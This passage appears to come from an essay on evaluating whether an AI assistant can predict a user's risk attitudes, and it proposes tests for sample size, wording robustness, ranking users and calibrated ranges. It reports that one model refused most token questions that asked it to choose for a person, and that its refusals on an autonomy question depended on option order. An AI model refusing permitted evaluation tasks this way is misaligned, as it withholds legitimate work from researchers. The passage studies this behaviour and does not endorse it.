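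One person gives too few answers for a precise result. With 13 questions and a true success rate of 74%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so the test needs hundreds of questions or many people. It should also include people and types of question that weren't used to build the assistant. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) did this for shopping decisions, using 30 new people and 20 new products, and compared the predictions with people's answers in two separate surveys. The result supports predictions about other people and products in the same pricing task, but not about different kinds of decision. For Mara, the new questions should include donations, medical risks and choices for other people as well as bets.

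Next, the tester should change the wording, the order of the options and the way the assistant has to reply, none of which should affect its choice for Mara. The tester should then replace Mara with the assistant itself, an unnamed adult, and another user whose answers were bolder. If the assistant has learned Mara's attitude, its choices should change when it receives the other user's answers. The tester should also count refusals as results. When Mikaelson and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, it refused 69% of the token questions in which it had to choose for a person. In a question about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

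With many users, the tester can also check whether the assistant correctly ranks them from most to least cautious as the stakes rise. An assistant that predicts the average for everyone can't rank them, even though it may get the average right. The order may change with the stakes, because one person's caution may grow faster than another's. But the tester should check any predicted change of order against the users' real answers, since some standard models of noisy choice produce such reversals by themselves.

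None of this covers stakes beyond about 20 times Mara's wealth, so the tester also needs invented principals whose utility curves are known. Two of them could have the same logarithmic curve up to 20 times their present resources, then continue with γ = 2 for the first and γ = 0.5 for the second. In the test gamble, the sure option is then better for the first and the risky option for the second. An assistant that sees only their answers up to that point, which are identical, should say it can't tell which option is better. If it confidently picks one, it is relying on its own disposition, its assumptions about people or a formula.

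For this reason the assistant should always give a range. Where the tester has Mara's answers, a 90% range should contain her true answer about nine times in ten, and the score should reward narrow ranges so that the assistant can't pass by making every range enormous. At stakes beyond those her answers cover, the range should include every curve that fits her answers about equally well. If they are consistent with any γ from 0.7 to 1.5, the risky option could be worth anything from 4 to 10^39 times her present resources. The assistant should give Mara that range, explain which assumptions lead to each end, and ask her what she would do with the resources.
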